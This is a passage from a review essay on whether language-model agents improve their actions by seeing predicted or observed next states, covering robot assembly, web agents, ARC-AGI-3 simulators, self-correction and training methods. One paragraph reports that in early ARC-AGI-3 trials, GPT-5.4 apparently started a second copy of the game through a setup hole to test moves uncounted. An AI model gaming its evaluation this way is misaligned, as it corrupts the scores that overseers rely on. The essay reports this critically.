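The most direct comparison of predicted and observed next states comes from a simulated robot. *Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReflectVLM, which Yang and colleagues later used as a baseline for their board-assembly robot. ReflectVLM's agent, also based on LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023), chooses actions such as "pick up" or "insert" for each interlocking piece. Most boards can be assembled only in certain orders.

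At each step, the agent proposes an action, and an image generator draws the table as it would look afterwards. The agent proposes its next action from the drawing, and this repeats for a few steps. The agent then sees the final drawing alongside the current view, the goal and its plan, and chooses the action to execute. In one example, it planned to pick up a purple brick, saw that the drawing showed little progress, and picked up a yellow one instead.

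Feng and colleagues also ran the agent with images from the simulator and with no future image. They trained the agent in three rounds, tested it on 100 new boards after each round, and averaged the results over five runs.

| What the agent saw before acting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No future image | 64.4% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 0.45 s |
| Generated image | 66.2% | 75.8% | 82.4% | 11.10 s |
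| Simulator image | 66.8% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 6.05 s |

After the third round, generated images raised the success rate by 0.2 points, or one success in 500 attempts, and made each step about 25 times slower. Simulator images raised it by 3.2 points. One would expect this order, but the evidence for it is weak. If the 500 attempts were independent, 3.2 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and simulator images had the lowest score of the three after the second round.

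Feng and colleagues also included a few test examples in the generator's training data to make its pictures more accurate, so it might have done worse on entirely new boards.

Most of the benefit came from training. An agent that never practised revising from future images reached 77.8%, while one that practised but saw no future images during the test reached 82.2%. Learning to revise apparently improved the agent's first draft, so there was less to correct with the images.

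### A judge for predicted web pages

Prediction suits live websites because the harness can't roll them back. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents WAC, an agent that puts a judge between the prediction and the revision.

The agent proposes several actions, and a world model describes the page that each would lead to. The judge answers a fixed set of questions about each description. Its answers determine a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the action seems to fail, make partial progress or complete the task, and the judge also writes a reason. If any score reaches a threshold, the harness runs the best action. Otherwise, the agent receives the rejected actions with the judge's reasons and proposes new ones. If no action reaches the threshold after a set number of rounds, the harness runs the best rejected action.

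The judge decides whether the outcome is good, since a next state alone doesn't settle that. But in the main experiment, Qwen3-VL-Plus, a 2025 model, filled all the roles, so the judge had no independent way to notice that the predicted page was wrong.

On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites, WAC completed 24.5%, while ReAct and WebDreamer each completed 22.7%. WebDreamer is an earlier method that predicts the outcomes of several actions and picks the best action, but can't request new actions. On 300 tasks on live websites, WAC completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and ReAct 12.7%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark.

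An even smaller test, on 56 tasks, isolated the correction loop. Adding it to WebDreamer raised the success rate from 32.1% to 33.9%, a difference of one task. Prediction helped more on the same tasks with GLM-4.5V, another 2025 model. ReAct completed 12, WebDreamer 19 and WAC 21. WebDreamer and WAC also make more calls than ReAct, so the gains can't all be credited to the predicted pages.

In another run, WAC started from a single proposal and completed 20 of the 56 tasks, the same number as when it started from several. If that holds on a larger set of tasks, asking for a correction could be an alternative to generating many candidates at the start, and could use less compute.

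### When predictions make the agent worse

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that predicted states often lowered success. They first gave the model Gemma-4-26B no next state, a noisy one or a perfect one. Its actions matched a teacher's less often with a noisy state than with none, and most often with a perfect one.

These conditions are close to what a direct test of revision needs, but agreement with a teacher is a weak substitute for measuring success. If the perfect states came from the teacher's recorded episodes, they also showed the result of the teacher's action, which would reveal the action the model was supposed to match.

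In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested two existing prediction methods by counting the tasks an agent completed in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with up to five attempts per task. One method retrieved a similar recorded transition as an example, and the other imagined up to five steps ahead. Across two models and two prompting styles, agents using these methods scored below an agent without a world model in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the worst case, imagining future steps lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld from 50.0% to 30.6%.

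This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results, though the method comes partly from their earlier work. Their procedure, which imagines several steps, raised Qwen3-4B's average from 12.3% to 23.0% in their tests. Zhang and colleagues adapted it so that the world model, rather than the agent, determined how far to look ahead. The difference may come from that change, the models or the prompts. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to assume that adding a predicted next state will help.

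The WorldEvolver system has the agent draft an action, see a predicted next state and then revise the action. After each real action, it also stores what happened and writes general rules from its wrong predictions, such as that examining an object doesn't move it. It shows the agent a prediction only if the world model gave the predicted words a very high average probability, often above 99.99%.

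The stored transitions were observed rather than predicted, so they can make more accurate predictions possible at later steps. For example, if the agent opened a drawer on its first attempt at a task, the model can use what was inside to predict the result of opening it on the second. With Gemma-4-26B, the stored transitions helped raise the share of exactly correct predictions on ALFWorld from 3.6% to 52.9%.

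More accurate predictions made little difference to success. On ScienceWorld, when Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory before each recorded episode, the share of correct predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. When they cleared it before each new task but kept it between attempts, success fell by only 1.1 points. A wrong prediction can affect success only if it changes the agent's action, and the agent changed its drafted action in just 5–17% of the steps where it saw a prediction.

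The gate was more useful, raising the success rate in all eight comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. With it, WorldEvolver beat the agent without a world model in six of eight cases (all four with Gemma and two of the four with GPT-5.4-mini), though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

With ReAct prompting, Gemma solved 36.7% of ScienceWorld tasks on its first attempt when it used WorldEvolver, compared with 28.9% without a world model. On ALFWorld, its first-attempt success rate fell from 22.4% to 19.4% with WorldEvolver. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the drawer example.

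The gate can't catch a wrong prediction when the world model is confident in it. Across all ALFWorld predictions, the world model's average confidence was 99%, while the word overlap between its predictions and the real replies was 76%. In one case, the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a garbage can. The memory contained successful pickups, so the world model predicted another, but the real reply was "Nothing happens".

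### Simulators that a model writes for itself

A world model can also be a program, with the advantage that the computer follows its rules exactly. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a simulator for each game while playing it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and scores more for using fewer actions.

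The agent writes its current theory of the game as Python code. A checking program replays everything seen so far and reports whether the code reproduces it. The agent then plans inside its own simulator, where it can try moves without taking actions in the real game, and passes the plan to an executor. The executor runs each action in both the simulator and the real game and compares the two screens. It stops at the first difference, and the agent's prompt includes an instruction to repair the code before continuing.

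The repaired simulator incorporates real evidence, since the mismatch came from an action that ran. But the agent gets this evidence only after acting, so a wrong rule can still waste a move or lose the level. If the agent loses the level, it has to restart, and the lost moves count against its score. The executor lets the agent revise the rest of the plan before running it.

In May 2026, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. Its average scores, relative to human efficiency, were 58% and 41%.

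Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed too early to a wrong theory and kept patching it. The checking program can't prevent this, because many sets of rules can reproduce a short history but predict different results for the next move. It might help to choose actions that would tell the theories apart, or to keep several simulators at once. Results also varied a lot between runs. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and the generally stronger GPT-5.5 scored 58%.

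It is also unclear how much the simulator contributed, because Rodionov has no clean comparison with an agent that doesn't write one. Simpler agents seemed to do about as well in early trials, but the test setup then had security holes that let agents find outside information. In one of those runs, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, which would have given it an exact simulator where it could try moves without having them counted. Rodionov has since changed the setup to block this.

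## How the benefit varies with model size and capability

In some studies of revision, larger models correct more mistakes, while in others smaller models gain more. Much of this difference comes from how researchers measure a gain and whose mistakes they use. GPT-5.5 completed nearly twice as many of Rodionov's games as GPT-5.4, which might suggest that stronger models get more out of seeing an action's result.

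### Size and capability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its capability is how well it does a task, which depends on its training as well as its size. Companies rarely publish the size of their proprietary models, so calling one "large" is a guess. Published sizes can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion of them for each token.

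Reinforcement learning can change a model's capability without changing its number of parameters. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after this training. Both versions continued from the same 191 histories, each containing a failed tool call. The trained version corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

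### Points gained and failures removed

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* gave seven models up to four chances to repair their failed Python programs, showing them the error message each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, whether Llama 3.1 8B (2024) or Qwen3 32B (2025) ranks higher depends on the measure.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 110 | 144 |
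| Failed | 54 | 20 |
| Repaired later | 16 | 8 |
| Gain in points | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Share of failures repaired | 29.6% | 40.0% |

The smaller model gained twice as many points because it had nearly three times as many failures to repair, but the larger model repaired a bigger share of its failures. The gain in points matters when deciding whether to add a repair step to a particular agent. The share is a better measure of a model's repair ability, although Qwen3 had only 20 failures, so each repaired program moves its share by five percentage points.

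Comparing models by points gained can also hide or exaggerate a difference between them. Llama 3.1 8B and the later Llama 3.3 70B gained 9.8 and 10.4 points, but the larger model repaired 60.7% of its failures, about twice the smaller model's share. In Liu and colleagues' Imagine-and-Act results, Qwen3-8B gained nearly three times as many points as GPT-5.4, yet both removed about a tenth of their failures.

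In the programming experiment, the models revised only programs that had failed tests, so they could not break a correct one. The share of programs repaired therefore measures repairs alone, whereas the figures from Yu and colleagues' SimRollout comparison are repairs minus any correct actions that revision made wrong.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* concludes that more capable models repair a larger share of their failures. This conclusion depends heavily on the 8B model, which repaired by far the smallest share. Among the other six, the two that did best on the first attempt, Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Maverick, repaired the smallest shares. One likely reason is that their remaining failures were harder.

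### A model's own errors get harder as it improves

Suppose every model can correct 40% of its easy errors and 15% of its hard ones. A weak model that makes 100 easy errors and 30 hard ones will correct about 34% of its errors overall. A strong model that makes only the 30 hard errors will correct 15%, although the two are equally good at correcting errors of the same difficulty.

This selection effect could explain the "accuracy-correction paradox" described in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026). GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then reviewed their wrong answers without outside feedback. The first two models date from 2024 or earlier, and the paper doesn't give the version of DeepSeek-Chat.

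| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Corrected in one round | 95% interval | Corrected in up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% | 6 (20.0%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% | 114 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% | 90 (60.8%) |

The one-round result is too uncertain to establish a paradox. A model with 94% accuracy leaves only 30 errors to study, and three more corrections would have put DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The gap between DeepSeek and the other two models combined is about 1.3 standard errors.

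The three-round gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the rate for several rounds is the highest a model reached in any one round, so it partly measures how often a model finds the right answer if it keeps trying. DeepSeek's 30 problems are the ones it is least likely to solve on another try, and they will include any problems for which the benchmark's reference answer is wrong.

The paper's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. It reports that 77% of DeepSeek's errors were misreadings of the problem or faulty logic, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were arithmetic slips. The explanation is plausible, but each model labelled its own errors. DeepSeek's percentages (44, 33 and 22) also can't come from all 30 of its errors, though they fit a sample of nine. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* found no such shift in programming, where stronger models had fewer failures but much the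 same mix of error types.

Giving the models a hint about the location of the error reversed their ranking. Each hint came from the model's own attempt to find the faulty step. The abstract reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8, a rate of 26.7%, while GPT-3.5's rate fell to 15.5% and Claude's to 12.8%. DeepSeek's interval is again very wide. Even so, because one added line of information reversed the ranking, it is a poor guide to what would happen if the models were shown a true next state.

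### The same errors for every model

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by planting errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15. The original model continued from the altered text as though it had written all of it. In a second version, every model continued from the same altered opening.

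The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the average published accuracy within each group. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Accuracy | Three models under 30B | Three models of 32–72B | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no inserted error | 88.8% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, error in the model's own opening | 10.7% | 50.4% | 89.3% |
| GSM8K, error in a shared opening | 11.4% | 36.5% | 87.0% |
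| MATH-500, no inserted error | 54.1% | 81.9% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500, error in the model's own opening | 19.3% | 55.9% | 90.0% |

Inserting an error in the model's own opening lowered the smaller models' accuracy on GSM8K by 78.1 points. Silver and colleagues report a loss of 41.7 points for the middle group, but their published accuracies give 45.1, which also matches their overall average. On MATH-500, the smaller models lost 34.8 points and the middle group lost 25.9. This gap is much narrower partly because the smaller models had less accuracy to lose, but they kept only 36% of their original accuracy, while the middle group kept 68%.

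Larger models were clearly better at recovering from these errors. Size may not be the reason, since Silver and colleagues didn't test one family at several sizes, and both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B are reasoning models. The setting also mattered, since QwQ solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems after an error in its own opening but only 24.0% after an error in the shared opening, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept it from starting to check its work.

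Tsui also planted identical errors but found a similar blind spot in small and large models. The two results are compatible because the blind spot depends only on the ratio of a model's accuracy on its own errors to its accuracy on a user's errors. If a larger model does better on both by the same factor, Silver and colleagues' measure would show the improvement, but the ratio wouldn't change.

Tests that use planted errors can favour strong models, because a strong model may easily spot a mistake it would never make, such as a changed decimal point. Errors collected from weaker models create a similar problem. Testing each model on its own errors can have the opposite effect and count against strong models.

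### Revising planted errors with user feedback

The studies by Silver and colleagues and Tsui gave the models no outside feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, from September 2026, measured what feedback adds. It took answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult user questions and corrupted each in four ways, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. A model then revised the corrupted answer with or without a simulated user's message about the mistake. Both conditions involve a second call, so the difference between them measures the value of the message.

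The "large" model is Gemini-3-flash-preview, whose size Google hasn't published, and the "small" one is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, also from 2025, revised about 400 of the answers. The percentages are the shares of revisions that another model judged to have fixed the planted mistake.

| Model | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
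| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, figures in the text | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, figures in the tables | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.5% | 54.7% | 6.2 | 12% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for Qwen3-8B without explaining the difference. In both sets, Qwen3-8B gained more than three times as many points as Gemini, but Gemini's failures fell by a slightly larger proportion. The paper's claim that smaller models benefit "far more substantially" is therefore true only if the benefit is measured in points gained.

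GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit a size trend on either measure. It is larger than Qwen3-8B and did about equally well without feedback, but it gained only a fifth as much.

The message in this test included the correction, such as "Other way around, X causes Y", so the model mainly had to apply it, whereas a next state doesn't tell the model how to fix its action. A smaller test on 400 answers was closer to showing a next state because the message described only what was wrong. In that test, Gemini removed about 46% of its failures and Qwen3-8B about 33%. The gap between the models was wider than in the larger test, which suggests that capability matters more when the model has to work out the correction, though Gemini had only about 55 failures in the smaller test.

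The comparison may also favour Gemini, because Gemini inserted the errors that it then repaired. On 1,000 answers from real conversations, success rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, which cut failures by 63% and 36% respectively. However, the judge agreed poorly with human annotators on these conversations.

### Test results at three sizes

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a cleaner test of size by using a single model family, Qwen2.5-Coder from 2024, on 378 Python problems. After a failed first program, each model had up to eight more attempts. In one condition, the prompt included the failed program, the input on which it failed, and the expected and actual outputs. In another, the model received only the original problem again.

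| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Solved after retries with test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved after fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Gain from retries with test results, in points | 12.2 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Share of failures removed | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| Compared with fresh attempts, in points | −6.1 | −4.3 | −1.0 |

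The 7B model gained the fewest points but eliminated the largest share of its failures. Neither figure measures the effect of the feedback alone, because all three models would have done better with fresh attempts. The last row shows a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases.

Verma found evidence against the idea that larger models understand test results better. When the prompt contained the failed program and only a notice that it was wrong, the models did about as well as they did with the full results. The differences were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of them significant. At every size, models that saw a failed program wrote something very similar again, much as Gumaan found with tool calls. Verma's explanation is that a larger model's failed program is closer to a working one, so staying near it does less harm.

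Verma also tested DeepSeek-Coder, an older family, and argues that this loss depends on capability rather than size. Qwen's 3B model and DeepSeek's 6.7B model solved similar shares of problems on the first attempt and lost similar amounts, 6.9 and 4.5 points. Across six configurations, first-attempt accuracy predicted the loss better than size did, with a correlation of 0.96. But the correlation with the logarithm of size was also fairly high, at about 0.79, and the data are limited, since two of the six configurations are the same model at different numerical precision.

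Feedback may start to beat fresh attempts somewhere above 8 billion parameters. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts than with error messages (79.9% against 76.8%), while Llama 3.3 70B did better with error messages (93.3% against 90.9%), though the sampling settings differed.

Even a cleaner comparison wouldn't show that the larger model used the error messages. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* compared both real and placebo feedback with resampling. Real feedback did 6.1 points worse than resampling for a Qwen2.5 model and 2.7 points better for a newer Qwen3.5 model. Placebo feedback did almost the same, 6.2 points worse and 3.2 points better. The newer model therefore seems to have benefited from working over several rounds, whatever the feedback contained.

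Other programming studies show a more complicated relationship with model size. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that systems of 1–3B models improved only when they received execution feedback, so small models can make some use of it. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), the mid-sized Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was the best at fixing earlier bugs, at 12.6%, ahead of both the smallest and the largest models. Nobody had told the models about the bugs, and they fixed them while restructuring the code as requested.

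### Recovering from an agent's mistakes

After a mistake, agents have to repair the environment as well as their answer. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Twelve models then continued from these situations with either no help, a notice that the agent had made an error, the location of the error, or a repair plan describing what the action had changed and how to undo it.

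The table shows results with the repair plan. A complete recovery also requires finishing the task and, if there is a user, telling them about the mistake.

| Model | Errors corrected | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 3% |
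| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 43% | 27% |

Size made almost no difference among the Qwen3 models, even though the largest had nearly 60 times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger gpt-oss and Llama models corrected more errors than the smaller ones, but they seldom recovered completely. Two mid-sized models from 2026 did better than all the larger open models from 2024 and 2025, which suggests that recent training matters more than size.

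GPT-6.1-sol, also from 2026, was tested on only 75 of the situations, which excluded the environment where corrections were rarest. It still had the best results on the customer-service tasks that every model attempted, correcting 42% of errors and fully recovering from 34%. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of errors on those tasks and fully recovered from none. The errors all came from ten open models, so they may have been easier for GPT-6.1-sol to correct than its own.

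On those customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol was also the only model that could use partial information. It corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% with a notice and 37% with the location. The other eleven models corrected none until they received a repair plan. An observed next state contains no repair plan, so this is some of the best evidence that a model has to be quite capable to benefit from seeing the next state. But Dokme and colleagues ran each model once per situation, and 37% of the customer-service errors is only 14 errors.

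The benefit of more explicit advice seems to depend less on capability. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) followed each failed tool call with an instruction to retry, change an argument or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32–70 billion. The main results don't include each group's starting rate, so it's unclear which group eliminated a larger share of its failures.

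They also ran a coding agent with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on six tasks with an unreliable data service. With the note, the larger model passed all six tasks, up from three, and the smaller one passed two, down from three. Similarly, *NeoHorse-1* (2026) reports that a 9B model kept testing and repairing its code until it passed, while a 4B model from the same family stopped after one attempt. Both results fit the idea that larger models persist better with feedback, but six tasks and one anecdote are too little evidence to establish it.

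The strongest models of mid-2026 may differ more in how they use feedback over many hours. *EdgeBench* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 came first and GPT-5.5 second, reports that stronger agents save their best solution, make focused changes and undo the ones that fail. This finding describes successful runs, so it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

### What the studies measured

| Study | Feedback | Source of errors | Models | Measure | Direction of the effect |
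|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | True next states | Model's own | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Task success | Stronger models gain more on ALFWorld; unclear on Sokoban |
| *How Many Tries Does It Take?* | Error messages | Model's own | Seven, from 8B up | Problems solved | No order in points; 8B lowest by share of failures |
| Verma | Test results | Model's own | Two families, 1.3B to 7B | Problems solved, against fresh attempts | Disadvantage shrinks with size and capability |
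| *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* | None | Model's own | DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku | Correction rate | Weaker models higher; uncertain after one round |
| Silver and colleagues | None | Planted | Seven, 7B to 671B | Accuracy after an error | Larger models higher |
| Tsui | None | Planted | 14 open models | Ratio of two accuracies | No clear trend |
| *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* | User's message | Planted | Gemini-3-flash-preview, Qwen3-8B | Mistakes fixed | Smaller model in points, larger by share |
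| Dokme and colleagues | Notice, location or repair plan | Other agents' real errors, mostly | Twelve, from 4B up | Errors corrected, full recovery | Strongest model highest; no consistent size effect |
| Woo and colleagues | Advice on what to do | Broken tools | 7–8B and 32–70B groups | Task success | Smaller models in points |

Figures from different rows don't measure the same benefit. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* counts everything a model gains after its first attempt, including what it would have gained just by trying again. The user-feedback study subtracts the gain from a revision made without the message, so its figures are smaller. Silver and colleagues start with sound reasoning and measure the damage from an error, not a correction rate or a gain from feedback. Dokme and colleagues include 72 errors that nobody had shown to be fixable, so their low percentages don't show that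 recovering from errors as an agent is harder than repairing a program.

Only Yu and colleagues show the model a next state before the action runs, and the three models they test differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

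## Training models to use next states

Training could improve a model's revisions, its judgement about when a draft needs revising, or the first draft itself. A better first draft could remove the need for a simulator or a second call. Practice at revising improved the first drafts of Feng and colleagues' robot agent, raising its success rate even in tests where it saw no future images.

A better first draft of the action is the most useful result in practice, because a simulator is often available during training but not when the agent is deployed.

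### Dyna-GRPO step by step

Yu and colleagues designed SimRollout for use in Dyna-GRPO, which builds on a common reinforcement learning method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. Each run has a return R, the sum of its rewards, and an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the responses in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. Every response in a run gets the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't identify which action made the run better or worse than average.

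Dyna-GRPO alternates between blocks of ordinary GRPO and blocks that include SimRollout. With Yu and colleagues' group size of eight, one step of a SimRollout block works like this:

1. The model plays the task four times with SimRollout, revising each draft after seeing the true next states.
2. It plays the task four more times without seeing any future states.
3. The harness strips the drafts and future states from the SimRollout runs, leaving the current state and the revised response at each move.
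4. A GRPO update on all eight runs teaches the model to write good revised responses straight away.
5. A second update uses the SimRollout runs with the drafts and future states put back, which teaches the model to revise.

The second update has its own advantage:

A_refine = 1 if the run succeeds and R > max(R̄, R̄_refine), and 0 otherwise

Here R̄ is the mean return of the four ordinary runs and R̄_refine is the mean return of the four SimRollout runs. Suppose all four SimRollout runs solve a Sokoban level, in 6, 6, 8 and 10 moves. With 10 points for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each move before the last, their returns are 9.5, 9.5, 9.3 and 9.1, with a mean of 9.35. If the mean return of the ordinary runs is no higher, only the two six-move runs earn credit.

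This credit applies to the whole run, so a harmful revision in a successful run gets as much credit as a helpful one. A failed run gets a score of zero rather than a negative one, so the second update never directly makes a bad revision less likely.

Removing the future states makes sense in Sokoban, where the model could have worked them out from the board. It is riskier in ALFWorld, where a revised response might mention a book on the dining table that only the simulator had revealed. Training then teaches the model to write about the book without having seen it. At best, the model learns where people tend to keep books, but it may also learn to state guesses as facts, like the trained model that listed the imagined contents of a dining table.

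### What the true next states added

To compare GRPO with Dyna-GRPO, Yu and colleagues started both from the same model, which they had trained to imitate their search procedure, ReSim. They used Qwen2.5-7B for the text games and Qwen2.5-VL-32B for AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a virtual phone. Neither trained agent used a simulator during the test.

| Test | GRPO | Dyna-GRPO | Gain in points |
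|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, new boards of the same size | 79.1% | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| Sokoban, larger boards | 67.8% | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 87.0% | 92.5% | 5.5 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 87.1% | 89.1% | 2.0 |
| AndroidWorld, familiar types of task | 35.3% | 40.7% | 5.4 |
| AndroidWorld, new types of task | 20.3% | 22.9% | 2.6 |

The published averages rose from 73.1% to 77.1% on Sokoban, from 87.0% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 27.8% to 31.8% on AndroidWorld. The Sokoban averages don't quite match the separate scores, which give a gain of about 3 points instead of 4.

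Dyna-GRPO was ahead in all six tests, but its lead was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The lead was also small compared with the gains from earlier training. On ALFWorld's familiar rooms, imitating ReSim had already raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 35.4% to 78.9%, and ordinary GRPO added another 8.1 points.

The imitation stage also used true next states, because ReSim's reasoning contains them. When Qwen2.5-7B imitated DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks instead, it reached only 58.9% on ALFWorld, much less than when it imitated ReSim. ReSim also chose better actions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the states. On Sokoban, imitating DeepSeek-R1 worked as well as imitating ReSim, but the resulting model wrote about twelve times as many tokens.

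Yu and colleagues attribute Dyna-GRPO's advantage to better simulation inside the model's reasoning. Dyna-GRPO's simulation score was 0.05 higher than GRPO's on both games, but better plans alone could explain that difference. Ordinary GRPO also raised success on ALFWorld by 8.1 points while its simulation score rose by only 0.01, so success can improve with hardly any change in the score.

Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but Dyna-GRPO used more compute because of SimRollout's second calls and the extra updates. As in the test of SimRollout alone, the comparison did not include a version in which the model revised without seeing the next states, so some of the gain may come from training on second attempts.

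### Learning when to revise

COMAP, released in June 2026, directly trains the decision to revise. Liu and colleagues trained an agent and a separate world model, both starting from the same Qwen3 model, and used Imagine-and-Act as a baseline.

The agent needs examples of drafts that are worth revising. To find them, the harness takes a state from an expert's demonstration and has the agent draft an action there. It then runs the task from that state twice, once starting with the draft and once with the expert's action, and the same agent chooses all later actions in both runs. If the expert's action leads to a better result, the harness labels the draft "revise" and uses the expert's action as the target. Otherwise, it labels the draft "keep".

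This label is better than checking whether the draft matches the expert's action, because an agent that opens the drawers in a different order from the expert may do just as well. But the label depends on how well the agent plays afterwards. If the agent fails from both starting points, the harness labels even a bad draft "keep". Liu and colleagues present COMAP as a way to improve agents without external rewards, but these labels require a measure of success.

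The agent learns to produce a revised action and a probability p that revising is worthwhile, given the current state, the draft action and a next state. During training, a gate selects either the world model's prediction or the real next state as that input. The gate compares the world model's prediction with that of a slowly updated copy that has access to the real next state. If the two predictions agree closely enough about what the action changed, the agent gets the world model's prediction. Otherwise, it gets the real state. As the world model improves, the agent gets predictions more often. After training, it gets only predictions.

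Another gate replaces the draft with the revision only if p is above 0.5, the agent's confidence in the new action is above 0.6, and the new action differs from the draft. SimRollout handles all of this with an instruction in the prompt.

The table gives average scores on the same six tests as before.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no training | 12.32% | 16.69% |
| Imitation of expert demonstrations | 42.44% | 55.21% |
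| Imitation, then Imagine-and-Act | 45.37% | 55.65% |
| Strongest competing method | 51.52% | 69.53% |
| COMAP | 60.15% | 72.11% |

Adding an imagined next state to the imitation-trained 8B model raised its average score by only 0.4 points, so a prediction in the prompt was not enough for a large gain. COMAP's world model also became far more accurate with training. Its prediction score for the 8B model averaged 90.3%, slightly above GPT-5.4's.

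For the 4B model, over 40% of COMAP's average lead over its strongest competitor comes from one test, ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms, where COMAP scored 70.7% and the competitor 48.5%. For the 8B model, the lead was between 1.7 and 3.5 points on every test, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars.

In the ablations on ALFWorld, removing the next state from the agent's input lowered success the most, by 9.8% for the 4B model and 24.1% for the 8B model. If these are percentage points, the 8B model lost roughly all of its advantage over imitation. Removing the action gate also lowered success. Freezing the world model after its initial training lowered its prediction score by 26.9% and 29.1%. The ablations show that the agent had come to depend on the next state, but without a test using mismatched states, they don't show how much the state's accuracy mattered.

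Liu and colleagues also measured how often revision did harm, which few studies do. Of the ALFWorld drafts that would have led to success, the agent changed 16% and spoiled 8%. Of all its revisions, 92% turned a failure into a success. These rates are possible only if more than 60% of the drafts in the sample would have failed, so the sample can't represent a typical run by an agent that completes most of its tasks. If 90% of drafts were good and the agent spoiled 8% of them, it would have to fix 72% of the bad drafts to break even. The WebShop figures contain an error, because the agent can't have spoiled 9% of the good drafts if it changed only 7% of them.

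Even after training, predicting many steps ahead hurt performance. On ScienceWorld, the 4B model's success rate fell from 51.6% with one predicted step to 24.8% with ten.

### Learning from the results of other actions

COMAP learns from whether an expert's action turned out better than the draft. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) used only the states that immediately followed each action. At each state in an expert's demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, and the harness runs them and records what happens, without needing a reward.

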